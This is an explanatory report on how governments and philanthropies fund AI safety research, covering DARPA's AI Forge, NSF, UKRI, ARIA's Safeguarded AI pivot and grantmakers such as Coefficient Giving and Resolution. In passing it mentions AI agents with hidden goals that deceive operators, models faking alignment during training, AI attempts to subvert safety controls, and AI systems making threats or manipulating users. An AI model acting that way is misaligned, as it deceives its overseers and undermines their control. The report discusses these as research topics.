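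Eight leading American AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped to choose the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA wants to combine the companies' models, computing power and expertise with universities' talent. In return, it offers the companies credibility in national security, help from leading academics, and a chance to shape how people verify future AI systems. Academics would get access to models they could not afford to build, but the companies would gain some influence over the tests their products have to pass. None of the companies had visibly joined by late August, when GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's public site, listed 129 universities and 13 government sponsors but no AI company.

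DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information sent to universities at the launch, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. It drew nearly 130 responses, which DARPA treats as proof of an urgent nationwide demand. The responses show that universities would like the money, but they would probably have replied whether or not the research was neglected.

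According to GovSignals, the first round capped projects at a lower figure, $1.5 million including labour and overheads, with cloud computing budgeted separately. Ten projects at that price would cost $15 million, which is more than CAISSI's annual allocation but only about 2% of what NSF seeks for AI in a year.

DARPA had announced no AI Forge awards by early December 2026. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* showed in late August that the first round had closed to applicants, but the company's site still listed no active projects. In late October, DARPA still described the programme's research funding in the future tense. AI Forge's money is therefore best counted as planned, not yet committed or spent.

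GovSignals says that AI Forge teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and adapt it. A hospital or a rival developer could then use a method that DARPA paid for, which makes AI Forge much closer to a public good than most defence research.

Because its mission is defence, DARPA also settles some questions before the research starts. One of the fifteen challenges concerns systems that keep learning after deployment. DARPA takes the position that their operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers how to protect them from tampering. None of the challenges is about which military tasks should be reserved for people. Better protection would make these systems safer, but it would also make commanders more willing to use them, so the net effect on safety depends on whether commanders would have used them anyway.

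Some people in AI alignment think the military's adoption of AI is a reason to take part. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, reprinted the programme manager's letter and called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military applications. DARPA seems to take misalignment seriously. In its agenda, it assumes that an AI agent may have learned goals that differ from its operator's, and asks for tests that could reveal deception. CAISSI's mandate doesn't mention the possibility of such goals or tests for deception.

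### Interpretability for operators and for scientists

DARPA wants interpretability methods that let an operator predict, explain and audit what a model will do in a critical situation. It objects that many current methods find only correlations, while an operator needs to know what caused a decision and how the model will behave under stress. It also wants researchers to test their methods in conditions that resemble real missions.

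NSF's reason is more general. It expects long-term foundational research to produce new technologies and, through them, breakthroughs in every field of science, and on this view the research is worth funding before anyone knows how it will be used. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2026, lists "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among many foundational research subjects, along with computer vision, robotics and faster chips. The chapter makes no separate argument for explainability and names no disaster that it would prevent.

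The difference matters when an agency has to choose between projects. Suppose one team proposes to work out exactly how a small model adds two numbers, and another proposes an alarm that predicts when a large model is about to fail but can't explain why. The first project is good science but has no obvious use on a battlefield, where an operator needs the alarm. DARPA asks for methods that trace failures without looking inside the model. Both projects have weaknesses as safety research, because the account of addition may never extend to a model that anyone uses, and the alarm could stop working after the next update without anyone knowing why.

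A joint programme could support both kinds of work. AI Forge's interpretability area includes ways to extract new scientific concepts from models and to judge research done by AI systems, which seem closer to NSF's interests than to the military's. But NSF has also adopted some of DARPA's language. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF assistant director, said in the agency's announcement that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for the benefit of national security, a reason that has little to do with safety or understanding.

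British officials have another reason to fund the subject. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, counts explainable AI among the areas in which Britain could lead the world. This is a sensible way to choose subjects for national success, but a weaker guide to safety, because the research a country does best may not be the research that prevents the most harm.

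### How much science councils spend, and on what

NSF asked for $655.2 million for AI in fiscal year 2026, about 3% more than the $635.7 million in its 2024 plan. The split between departments changed much more than the total. AI funding for computer science would fall from $342.2 million to $284.5 million, while funding for biology would rise from $20 million to $50 million and for most geoscience programmes from about $2 million to $24 million. NSF appears to have been moving money from the study of AI towards the use of AI in other sciences, though it warns that these sums may overlap with other topics. Interpretability researchers would more naturally apply to the computer science department, whose AI budget was shrinking.

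NSF's *Super Intelligence*, a web page renamed under September's executive order, put the agency's investment in all AI work at over $700 million a year. NSF did once create a dedicated safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but that figure doesn't show how much of the agency's other AI work would count as safety research, and most of it clearly wouldn't.

AI has protected NSF's budget to some extent. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by $4.9 billion, or 55.8%, but keeping AI funding at the previous year's level, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress refused and gave NSF $8.75 billion, a cut of 3%, according to the Association of American Universities. The White House proposal still gave researchers a reason to present their work as AI research when applying for grants.

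Politicians also influence what the money is for. NSF's *Summary tables* for its 2027 budget request describe its main research themes, including AI, as supporting the Trump administration's priorities. Scientific American (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had promised $5 billion for AI in science, some of it from NSF, even though total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Helping chemists use AI may be worthwhile, but it does little to make AI safe and could leave less money for people who study its failures.

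NSF's other main reason for funding AI research is to train people. In its budget request, it promises to develop the next generation of AI researchers and to keep supporting a pilot scheme that gives academics computing power and data. This training may matter as much for safety as any particular result, because government institutes and safety teams need to hire people who understand how models work. But a doctoral student who learns to interpret a model can also get a job making models more capable, and a science council has no reason to discourage this.

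In Britain, UKRI has £38.6 billion to spend over the four financial years from 2026–27, according to its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. It has committed £1.6 billion of this directly to AI, its biggest single area of investment. National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy* adds that this includes work UKRI will do for a government department, and that the final allocations depend on detailed delivery plans. That may be why Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) gave a slightly lower figure, with AI spending rising to almost £400 million a year by 2030. The £1.6 billion would average £400 million a year across the four years.

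UKRI's reasons are mostly economic and social. The foreword to its AI strategy, published in February 2026, refers to growth, better health and better public services. According to the OECD, one of the strategy's six priorities is "championing responsible AI". That phrase can cover privacy and fairness as well as the prevention of serious harm, so it gives little idea of how much safety research to expect. Training is also important. SES, a group of universities that will help to lead two new AI laboratories, says in *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research* that the money will attract researchers and create openings for PhD students.

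UKRI still defends curiosity-driven research for its long-term benefits, but Times Higher Education reported that the money for it would stay broadly flat. A British academic with an unusual idea about how models work may therefore be more likely to win funding by presenting it as a contribution to an AI priority than as an interesting question.

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has to serve European competitiveness and EU policy as well as science. Its founding regulation confined its research to civil uses, so it can't use DARPA's military argument. It has funded AI safety work mainly under the name of "trustworthy AI", on the theory that people and firms will adopt systems they can trust. Its collaborative projects normally need at least three organisations from three countries. This spreads expertise across Europe, but administrators at each organisation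 have to agree before the group can apply.

Canada leaves more of the choice of safety problems to researchers. CIFAR handles the academic part of the Canadian safety institute's research. Since 2017 it has also led a national AI strategy that pays for positions to attract leading researchers and keep them in the country, so it can ask an established group of academics which safety problems they want to study. The best reason to ask them is that they may notice a danger before officials do. But they may also prefer problems that lead to good papers, which is presumably why Canada gives the government's own questions to the National Research Council.

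### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. An ARIA programme must aim for something that could bring large social and economic returns and would be unlikely to happen without the agency. When the first call for proposals opened, Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said in ARIA (2024) that society would get the benefits of AI only if it could verify what AI systems produce.

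The original plan depended on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. For a power grid, engineers would model the grid mathematically and write down the conditions it must never reach. An AI system would then propose how to run the grid, with a proof that its proposal avoids those conditions, and a "gatekeeper" would reject any proposal whose proof failed.

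ARIA hoped that a few such successes would show that AI can be both useful and provably safe. Governments and developers might then agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, which would reduce the danger from advanced systems in general. The engineering was hard, but the agreement was the weakest step, because no research programme could bring it about by itself.

The plan began to change in November 2025. ARIA had planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one nonprofit that would build AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, recalled telling colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably choose none of the teams. He expected the leading AI companies to produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway. The agency's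 chief technology officer asked why they didn't simply stop, and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA decided not to spend £18 million on capabilities that were about to become available commercially, even though it had already paid up to five teams to work for three and a half months on full proposals. That preparation had a cost, but spending the £18 million would have been worse. Few public funders consider so strictly what would happen without their funding, and fewer still do so when a competition is nearly over.

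ARIA had planned to demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, as a safer alternative to offering powerful models through an ordinary chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency then cancelled the second phase of that work and turned to cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent. Dalrymple became an adviser, and his colleague Nora Ammann took over as director.

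By May 2026 the programme had a new theory of change. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient. The £18 million went to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Ammann hopes the work will lead to verified systems that people use, cheaper tools for everyone else, and evidence that changes what engineers and regulators believe is possible.

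The new plan has some precedent. About a decade ago, a DARPA programme called HACMS produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people aboard. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. But the effort of writing proofs grew too fast as systems got bigger, and ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work.

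Software that has been proven to meet its specification can still be open to a kind of attack that the engineers forgot to rule out. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, more depends on people checking the specifications and assumptions. ARIA's answer is to have a separate team attack each verified system, while the builders work in eight-week cycles so that they can respond quickly.

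The change of course also means the programme now addresses a different danger. The gatekeeper was supposed to restrain powerful AI itself, whereas verified software mainly protects against people who use AI to break into computer systems. It would offer some defence against a misaligned AI that tried to do the same, but it would not stop that AI from giving bad advice or manipulating its users. The programme's title and £59 million budget stayed the same, so anyone who classified it by its original aims would now overstate what Britain spends on controlling advanced AI.

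It is too early to say whether the new version will work. ARIA closed its first cybersecurity competition on 1 July 2026, but in early December its *Safeguarded AI* funding page still listed the winners as due to be announced in the coming months. The agency now accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter, but does not have to fund any.

### Is peer review too slow for AI safety?

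Under peer review, ARIA could not have abandoned a competition after one conversation. At NSF, reviewers assess a proposal's intellectual merit and wider benefits before an official recommends whether to fund it. That makes it harder for an official to reward friends or favour topics a minister has recently mentioned. It also gives someone outside the agency a chance to notice a bad method. This outside check is especially valuable in safety research, because a flawed test can lead people to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

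Peer review protects less than its defenders sometimes imply. Reviewers compare proposals, but politicians decide how much money there is and what it is broadly for, as NSF's recent budgets show. Specialists also tend to be comfortable with their own methods. A further problem in AI safety is that many of the people who know most about the strongest models work for the companies that make them.

Government grants are also slow. NSF generally takes about six months to tell applicants its decision, and Horizon Europe's rules allow eight months between the deadline and a signed grant agreement. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only months, so a proposal to study how well closed models' safeguards hold back hackers could be out of date before reviewers finish reading it. The delay matters much less for a mathematical project or a study of how models represent facts,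 since those questions will still be open next year.

AI Forge's designers have tried to save time. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, an ordinary funding call from the same office, gave teams about eleven weeks in the summer of 2026 to prepare proposals. AI Forge first asks for an abstract of no more than five pages, then invites a few applicants to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". A Governing Council chooses the winners.

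Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the programme. It publishes the calls, passes submissions to the Council, tells teams the results and negotiates a subcontract with each winner. DARPA's request for information suggests that the agency wanted such a body to speed up contracting. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract with federal terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, what had delayed them. A nonprofit can make these agreements without putting each one through a government contracting office.

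This only deals with the delay after a decision, and the complaint about peer review is that the decision itself takes too long. The Council still has to read the abstracts, hear the pitches and agree. AI Forge's first round had closed by late August, and more than three months later DARPA had still not announced a winner, so the programme has not yet proved faster than NSF. Later rounds may be faster because the organisers won't have to enrol 129 universities again.

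AI Forge also gives up some of the protections of peer review. Each university may submit only one abstract per round, on one challenge, so a university with three good ideas has to drop two before any outside expert sees them. Lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents. GovSignals mentions a technical review, but in late August its site did not list the Council's members, so it is hard for rejected teams to judge whether the people who turned them down understood the work.

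The administrator also has its own interests. Riverside Research (2026) describes itself as a national security nonprofit, and in October it announced DARPA funding to develop a radar sensor with Oklahoma State University. There is no sign of a conflict in the awards, since that university was not on AI Forge's list and the Council, not Riverside, picks the winners. But an organisation that depends on DARPA for contracts is unlikely to object if the agency steers the programme badly.

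The programme could recover much of the lost protection without losing much time. It could send each shortlisted five-page abstract to two specialists who have no stake in the outcome and ask for a page of comments within a fortnight.

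## How do philanthropies decide what to fund?

A foundation does not have to persuade a minister, review panel or legislature, so its funding decisions depend heavily on what its few donors and their advisers believe about AI. The largest funder of this kind is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Good Ventures still provides most of its money.

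### Why Coefficient Giving funds AI safety

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, judge importance by the worst that could happen. They name three dangers: extreme misuse, such as an engineered pathogen or surveillance that keeps an authoritarian government in power; loss of control over AI agents; and military and information systems that change so fast that states blunder into conflict. They argue that companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to prevent such disasters. Berger and Oehlsen are usually sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms.

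Coefficient began funding this work in 2015, when few philanthropists were interested in it. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that by 2036 AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even a 10% chance of so large a change is a good reason to prepare, so Coefficient didn't have to think the change was likely.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) compares AI with climate change to assess how neglected AI safety is. Philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, which Coefficient estimated to be about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The comparison is already dated, since Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It also leaves out spending by governments and companies, which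 also affects how neglected the field is.

The newest reason is urgency. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software, and the revenue of the leading companies. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls doubting that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and half expecting progress to slow each year. It didn't, and he now treats continued fast progress as the default, though he concedes that extrapolating from recent growth is also how bubbles form. Coefficient still hedges by having one team plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others work by subject and allow for longer timelines.

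Coefficient also expects a large increase in philanthropic money, much of it from AI company shares. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient argues that they can do more with money now than with money in two years. This fits the neglectedness test, since a dollar does more good before other funders arrive. If the new money doesn't come, a research group that had tripled its staff because of the forecast would have to shrink or depend on Coefficient indefinitely.

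### What the $1 billion covers

Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to what it calls technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year. Fieldbuilding includes courses, fellowships and career grants, so only part of the money pays for research. Coefficient funds biosecurity separately. It gave $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in about the first eight months of 2026, and some of the work this funds would also protect people against AI-designed pathogens.

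Coefficient Giving reports that its funding for technical AI safety grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. If the larger category includes all of this, technical safety made up less than half of the $351 million. Berger also writes in his letter that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that total covers all its causes, including malaria and farm animal welfare.

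These sums are commitments, and many will take years to pay out. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert safety measures. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

The growth in its AI giving surprised Coefficient. In March 2026 Berger warned that this giving might not rise dramatically that year, because he preferred that staff build new organisations that could use more money later. Six months later, commitments were on track to reach nearly three times the previous year's total.

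### From open calls to founder searches

In early 2025 Coefficient was asking researchers to come forward with ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, grouped into five clusters:

- adversarial testing, in which one team tries to make an AI system safe and another tries to break it
- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends during training to share its developers' aims
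- model transparency, which uses what happens inside a model to predict or change its behaviour
- "trust from first principles", which looks for theoretical grounds for relying on a model
- other approaches, including new plans for aligning superintelligent systems

Two scenarios shaped the list. In one, businesses, governments and armies rely on AI agents of roughly human ability that have accidentally acquired goals of their own. In the other, AI far exceeds human ability, and safety methods fail because they depended on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

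Coefficient marked eight of the areas as favourites, four of them in adversarial testing. It set a high bar for three others, including "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". It admitted that the list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew, so an area's absence from the list was weak evidence that Coefficient thought it unimportant.

In January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed a call for work on AI governance that it had hoped to keep open indefinitely. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that Coefficient wanted more of its staff to look for critical gaps and fill them. This is evidence of a change of strategy. The closure of the separate technical call in April 2025 is not, because that call closed on its planned date.

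Coefficient Giving rarely receives good applications for the work it most wants done. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists some projects that nobody was making a serious effort to build, including software that would let developers train and run a leading model entirely within a secure computing environment, and technology for verifying that countries were keeping to an AI treaty. Coefficient therefore does "active grantmaking", in which its staff work out what organisation ought to exist, find someone to lead it and persuade that person to take the money.

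Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* extended this approach in September 2026 with a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. The project employs talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient especially wants founders from the leading AI companies, who know the technology but might do more good elsewhere.

EA Funds, a charity that runs several grantmaking funds, argues for continuing to take applications from anyone. It says a funder who starts with a view of what should exist will find projects that someone already knows about, while open applications turn up projects that nobody thought to request. One of Coefficient's favourite successes supports this. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to some students who wanted to run a summer programme preparing software engineers for AI safety work. The programme started with five fellows and no permanent full-time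 staff. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Active grantmaking is probably right for treaty verification, where the gap is obvious and few people would start work without a promise of funding. It is less suited to basic research, where the funder may not know what is missing.

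### Is staff time really the main limit?

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on increasing its impact. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance and policy, estimated in May 2026 that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. The lower estimate is close to the existing average of about $33 million per person, based on $1 billion a year and roughly 30 people working on AI safety grants.

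The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced by Muehlhauser's post. In a comment, he named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including MATS and the model evaluator METR. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another AI safety funder, hires people, sometimes including him, to investigate for a month or two and recommend millions of dollars in grants. He argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that SFF may be doing harm if it doesn't.

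Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation may still lack money:

1. It wants to diversify its funders, and money from other sources is scarcer.
2. It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
3. Coefficient funded it recently and can't check every few months whether it needs more.
4. It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate.

Only the last two are staff shortages. Muehlhauser added that most of the new staff time, at least on his team, would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which need far more work per dollar than judging applications. The shortage is therefore real but partly a result of the strategy. Coefficient could spend faster by renewing more grants and searching for fewer founders. It believes the money would do less good that way, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check.

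### A $160 million bet on theory

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is for Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July and puts the sum at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. The sum is also about twice AISI's annual budget.

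Coefficient's grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for regranting. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution reports that six weeks passed between its first conversation with Coefficient and confirmation of the grant.

Resolution's founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution. He previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish the method of training models on human feedback. Daniel Murfet, the head of research at Timaeus, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Coefficient had previously given Timaeus two grants totalling $1,557,000, about 1% of the new sum, according to Open Philanthropy's grants database.

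The scientific argument starts from the limits of testing. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, a statistician can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 3 times in 10,000 in similar situations. But nobody can run a realistic test of what the model would do if it managed a company for a year or became much more intelligent than the people checking its work. The founders of Resolution call most of the AI companies' methods "reactive", because the methods work but give little insight into whether or when they will fail. The founders want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training will continue elsewhere.

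Such reasons could come from a better scientific account of how neural networks learn. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data and a network's design determine the network's behaviour in new situations. They could also come from an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if the developer uses enough data and training time. Theorists have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution aims to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training and then bring real training closer to those assumptions, rather than supply a proof for neural networks themselves. Even then, an asymptotic proof may not show how much data is enough.

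Resolution's founders argue that AI safety research needs game theory and learning theory together. In debate, a proposed safety method, AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can find the truth. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy, but that result would be useless if ordinary training never led the systems to that strategy. Learning theory could help determine whether training would do so. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that exchange ideas every six months would get only a few chances to do so beforehand, so Resolution wants researchers in both fields to work together daily.

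Much of the money will pay for AI models to help with the research. The founders think theory makes this safer, since a mistaken idea has to pass both a proof and an experiment. They are not confident that automated research will succeed in time, and say all their approaches could fail.

The grant adds less to the field than one might expect from $160 million, because several of the people it supports were already working on alignment. Britain's institute has lost its chief scientist and part of its alignment team. Those researchers get far more computing power and the freedom to criticise AI companies loudly, and they give that freedom as a reason for not joining one. But they are not fully independent, because Coefficient will at first be Resolution's only funder. Coefficient itself wrote in October 2025 that many of its top grantees want no more than a minority of their money from one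 source.

### What would show that the bet had failed?

Resolution promises either to make progress towards higher-confidence alignment or to find evidence that alignment is hard. Both would be valuable, but if both count as success, its supporters would have to call few outcomes a failure. The conditions on the $52 million don't solve this problem, because Resolution could reach its target of 40 to 80 staff within two years, use all its computing power and still learn nothing important about alignment.

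The fairest test would be for Resolution to predict how several models will behave in situations their developers haven't tried, and for an outside group to check the predictions. If by mid-2028 its theories predicted no better than ordinary testing, it would have failed at what distinguishes it from the AI companies. Another sign of success would be a leading developer changing its training because of Resolution's work. Its founders concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build their largest models.

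A discouraging result should count as a success only if it is specific. A proof that debate fails under conditions common in real training would give developers a reason to stop relying on it. A report that researchers tried for two years and found it difficult would not, because they might have missed an approach that works.

Coefficient should also count what other groups lose when Resolution hires their researchers. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than train beginners, and its founders acknowledge that this could worsen the shortage of people able to start new organisations and leave fewer opportunities for junior researchers. Even if Resolution is productive, funding it could be a poor use of money if the researchers it hired would have achieved as much where they were.

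Settling these tests soon would help because Resolution could ask other donors for $1 billion or more. If the early work goes well, it hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million.

### Funders with other reasons

Coefficient mostly funds work to make AI safer as companies build it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds SFF, also wants to restrict what those companies build. His priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. A funder with these aims may value a way to switch off AI chips remotely more than a way to align the models that run on them, because the off-switch could still work if alignment failed. Tallinn also supports positive uses of AI, such as healthcare technology.

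The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants have usually totaled $30 million to $40 million a year. Most go to reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, and temporary advisers recommend them through a system called the S-process. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes three groups of advisers, one each for a main track, a freedom track and a fairness track. Applicants could ask to be considered for either special track, so a proposal about concentrated power could be judged on more than how much it would help prevent extinction.

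Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. It runs some funds, including one for AI and one for "digital minds", but most of the money it moves goes directly from donors to the groups it recommends. Its reasons for a grant therefore have to satisfy the donor as well as its own researchers. Advisers can also direct money to work that the largest funder can't support well. Coefficient Giving, which also advises other donors, says that some conservative policy groups are a poor fit for Good Ventures and benefit from donors who share their politics. It estimates that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving is looking for donors, so it has an interest in that estimate, but its reasoning makes sense for policy work, where a group's credibility depends partly on who funds it.

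Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Work on cooperation addresses a danger that research on a single model can miss. Two AI systems might each do what their owners want and still cause a disaster, for example by making threats in a negotiation and then carrying them out. AI welfare work concerns possible harm to AI systems rather than harm from them, so a grant to study whether models can suffer isn't AI safety spending in the sense used here.

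Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, treats safety as a subject for academic science. It launched its AI safety programme with $10 million to support foundational research. Its wider AI work focuses more on beneficial uses and faster progress. Its reasons are therefore closer to a science council's than to Coefficient's, although it doesn't have to follow a government's priorities.

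The smallest grants have come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000 and totaling just under $35 million. In 2026, EA Funds announced that the fund was closing and that a new Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team, would take over much of its role. The new fund's grants will typically be below $150,000. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that large foundations rarely find it practical to assess requests of that size.

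Published figures for these funders measure quite different things.

| Funder | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | $266 million | Money directed to reducing AI risk from 2018 to June 2026, including gifts by donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Planned giving in 2026 |
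| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million | Planned grants in 2026, most of them concerning AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Size of its AI safety science programme at launch |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35 million | All grants since 2017 |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million | Seed money, before further fundraising |

With $1 million, the Transformative AI Fund could make 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. Unless it raises much more, others will mostly decide which small projects survive.

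### Hits-based giving

EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few great successes to make up for the rest. This approach, called hits-based giving, resembles how venture capitalists invest in start-ups.

In a hypothetical example, a donor has $1 million to divide into ten grants of $100,000. Ten safe projects would each do $150,000 worth of good, or $1.5 million in all. Ten long shots would each have a 5% chance of doing $5 million worth of good and otherwise achieve nothing. Each long shot has an expected value of 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000, so the ten together have an expected value of $2.5 million. The donor should prefer the long shots, even though the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

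Critics object that this reasoning makes a funder very hard to hold to account. If the true chance of success were 2% rather than 5%, the long shots would be worth only $1 million and the donor should have chosen the safe projects. But ten failures in a row would hardly help to show which figure was right, since the chance of that happening is 60% if the success rate is 5% and 82% if it is 2%. So a funder with poor judgement can explain away a long run of failures as bad luck.

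It is easier to check whether a donor was too optimistic when the donor makes many grants. With 100 long shots, the chance of no successes is about 0.6% if each has a 5% chance, and 13% if each has a 2% chance. A hundred failures would therefore be a strong sign that the donor had been too optimistic. The Long-Term Future Fund made enough grants for this kind of check, provided that people can agree on what counts as a success. Resolution is a single bet, 4.6 times as large as all of that fund's grants combined, so the only way to judge it before it ends is by its interim results.

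Coefficient Giving has stronger evidence for some of its grants outside AI safety. It reports that its largest grant of any kind, made jointly with GiveWell, provides $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Staff can count the nets and use earlier trials to estimate how many children the nets save. No trial can measure how much a theorem about AI safety reduces the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

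The funders' best reply is that demanding proof would have ruled out much of the work that later turned out to be useful. When Coefficient started in 2015, there were few researchers and hardly any results to assess. It gave grantees freedom to explore, and it points to what some of them achieved. It supported Redwood Research's early work on control, and AISI now does research of that kind. Another grant paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that government institutes run on models before companies release them.

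Adoption by a government institute is good evidence, because the people who chose the test had no reason to make Coefficient look good. The MATS figures are weaker evidence, because they show where alumni work but not whether that work makes AI safer or whether the same people would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient chose both examples from hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and without a record of the failures, they can't show whether the successes justified the money spent on grants that failed.

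Coefficient also replies that it doesn't fund only people who agree with it. It supported one group that found language models could help people with little laboratory training develop pathogens, and another, RAND, that found the models of the time didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. Funding people with different views guards against wishful thinking about the dangers, but it helps less in finding out which grants worked.

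### Speed, scrutiny and the record of past grants

Coefficient has reduced its internal review to move faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation, while NSF would typically have needed about six months. Tsimerman plans to establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

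Nobody needed to check Tsimerman's mathematics in those 12 days, but it is harder to judge whether mathematicians who join the institute will work on problems that matter for safety. A second reviewer with experience of AI research might have helped with that. Coefficient argues that the people closest to a grant know most about it, and says it removed steps mainly for proposals clearly above its standard. But a reviewer is supposed to check, among other things, whether the lead investigator's confidence is justified.

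The case for speed is much stronger for small grants. An outside expert might charge $10,000 to spend a week on a proposal, which is a fifth of a $50,000 grant but only 0.1% of a $10 million one. A week's delay could also leave an unemployed researcher unable to pay rent, while a new institute could probably wait. Coefficient could reasonably approve small grants on one signature and pay for an outside opinion on every grant above, say, $5 million.

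MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a fellowship in which trainees, under a mentor, help lead grant investigations and write assessments of importance, neglectedness and tractability. This is a sensible way to train grantmakers, who are scarce. It also shows how closely connected the field is, because MATS is one of Coefficient's grantees.

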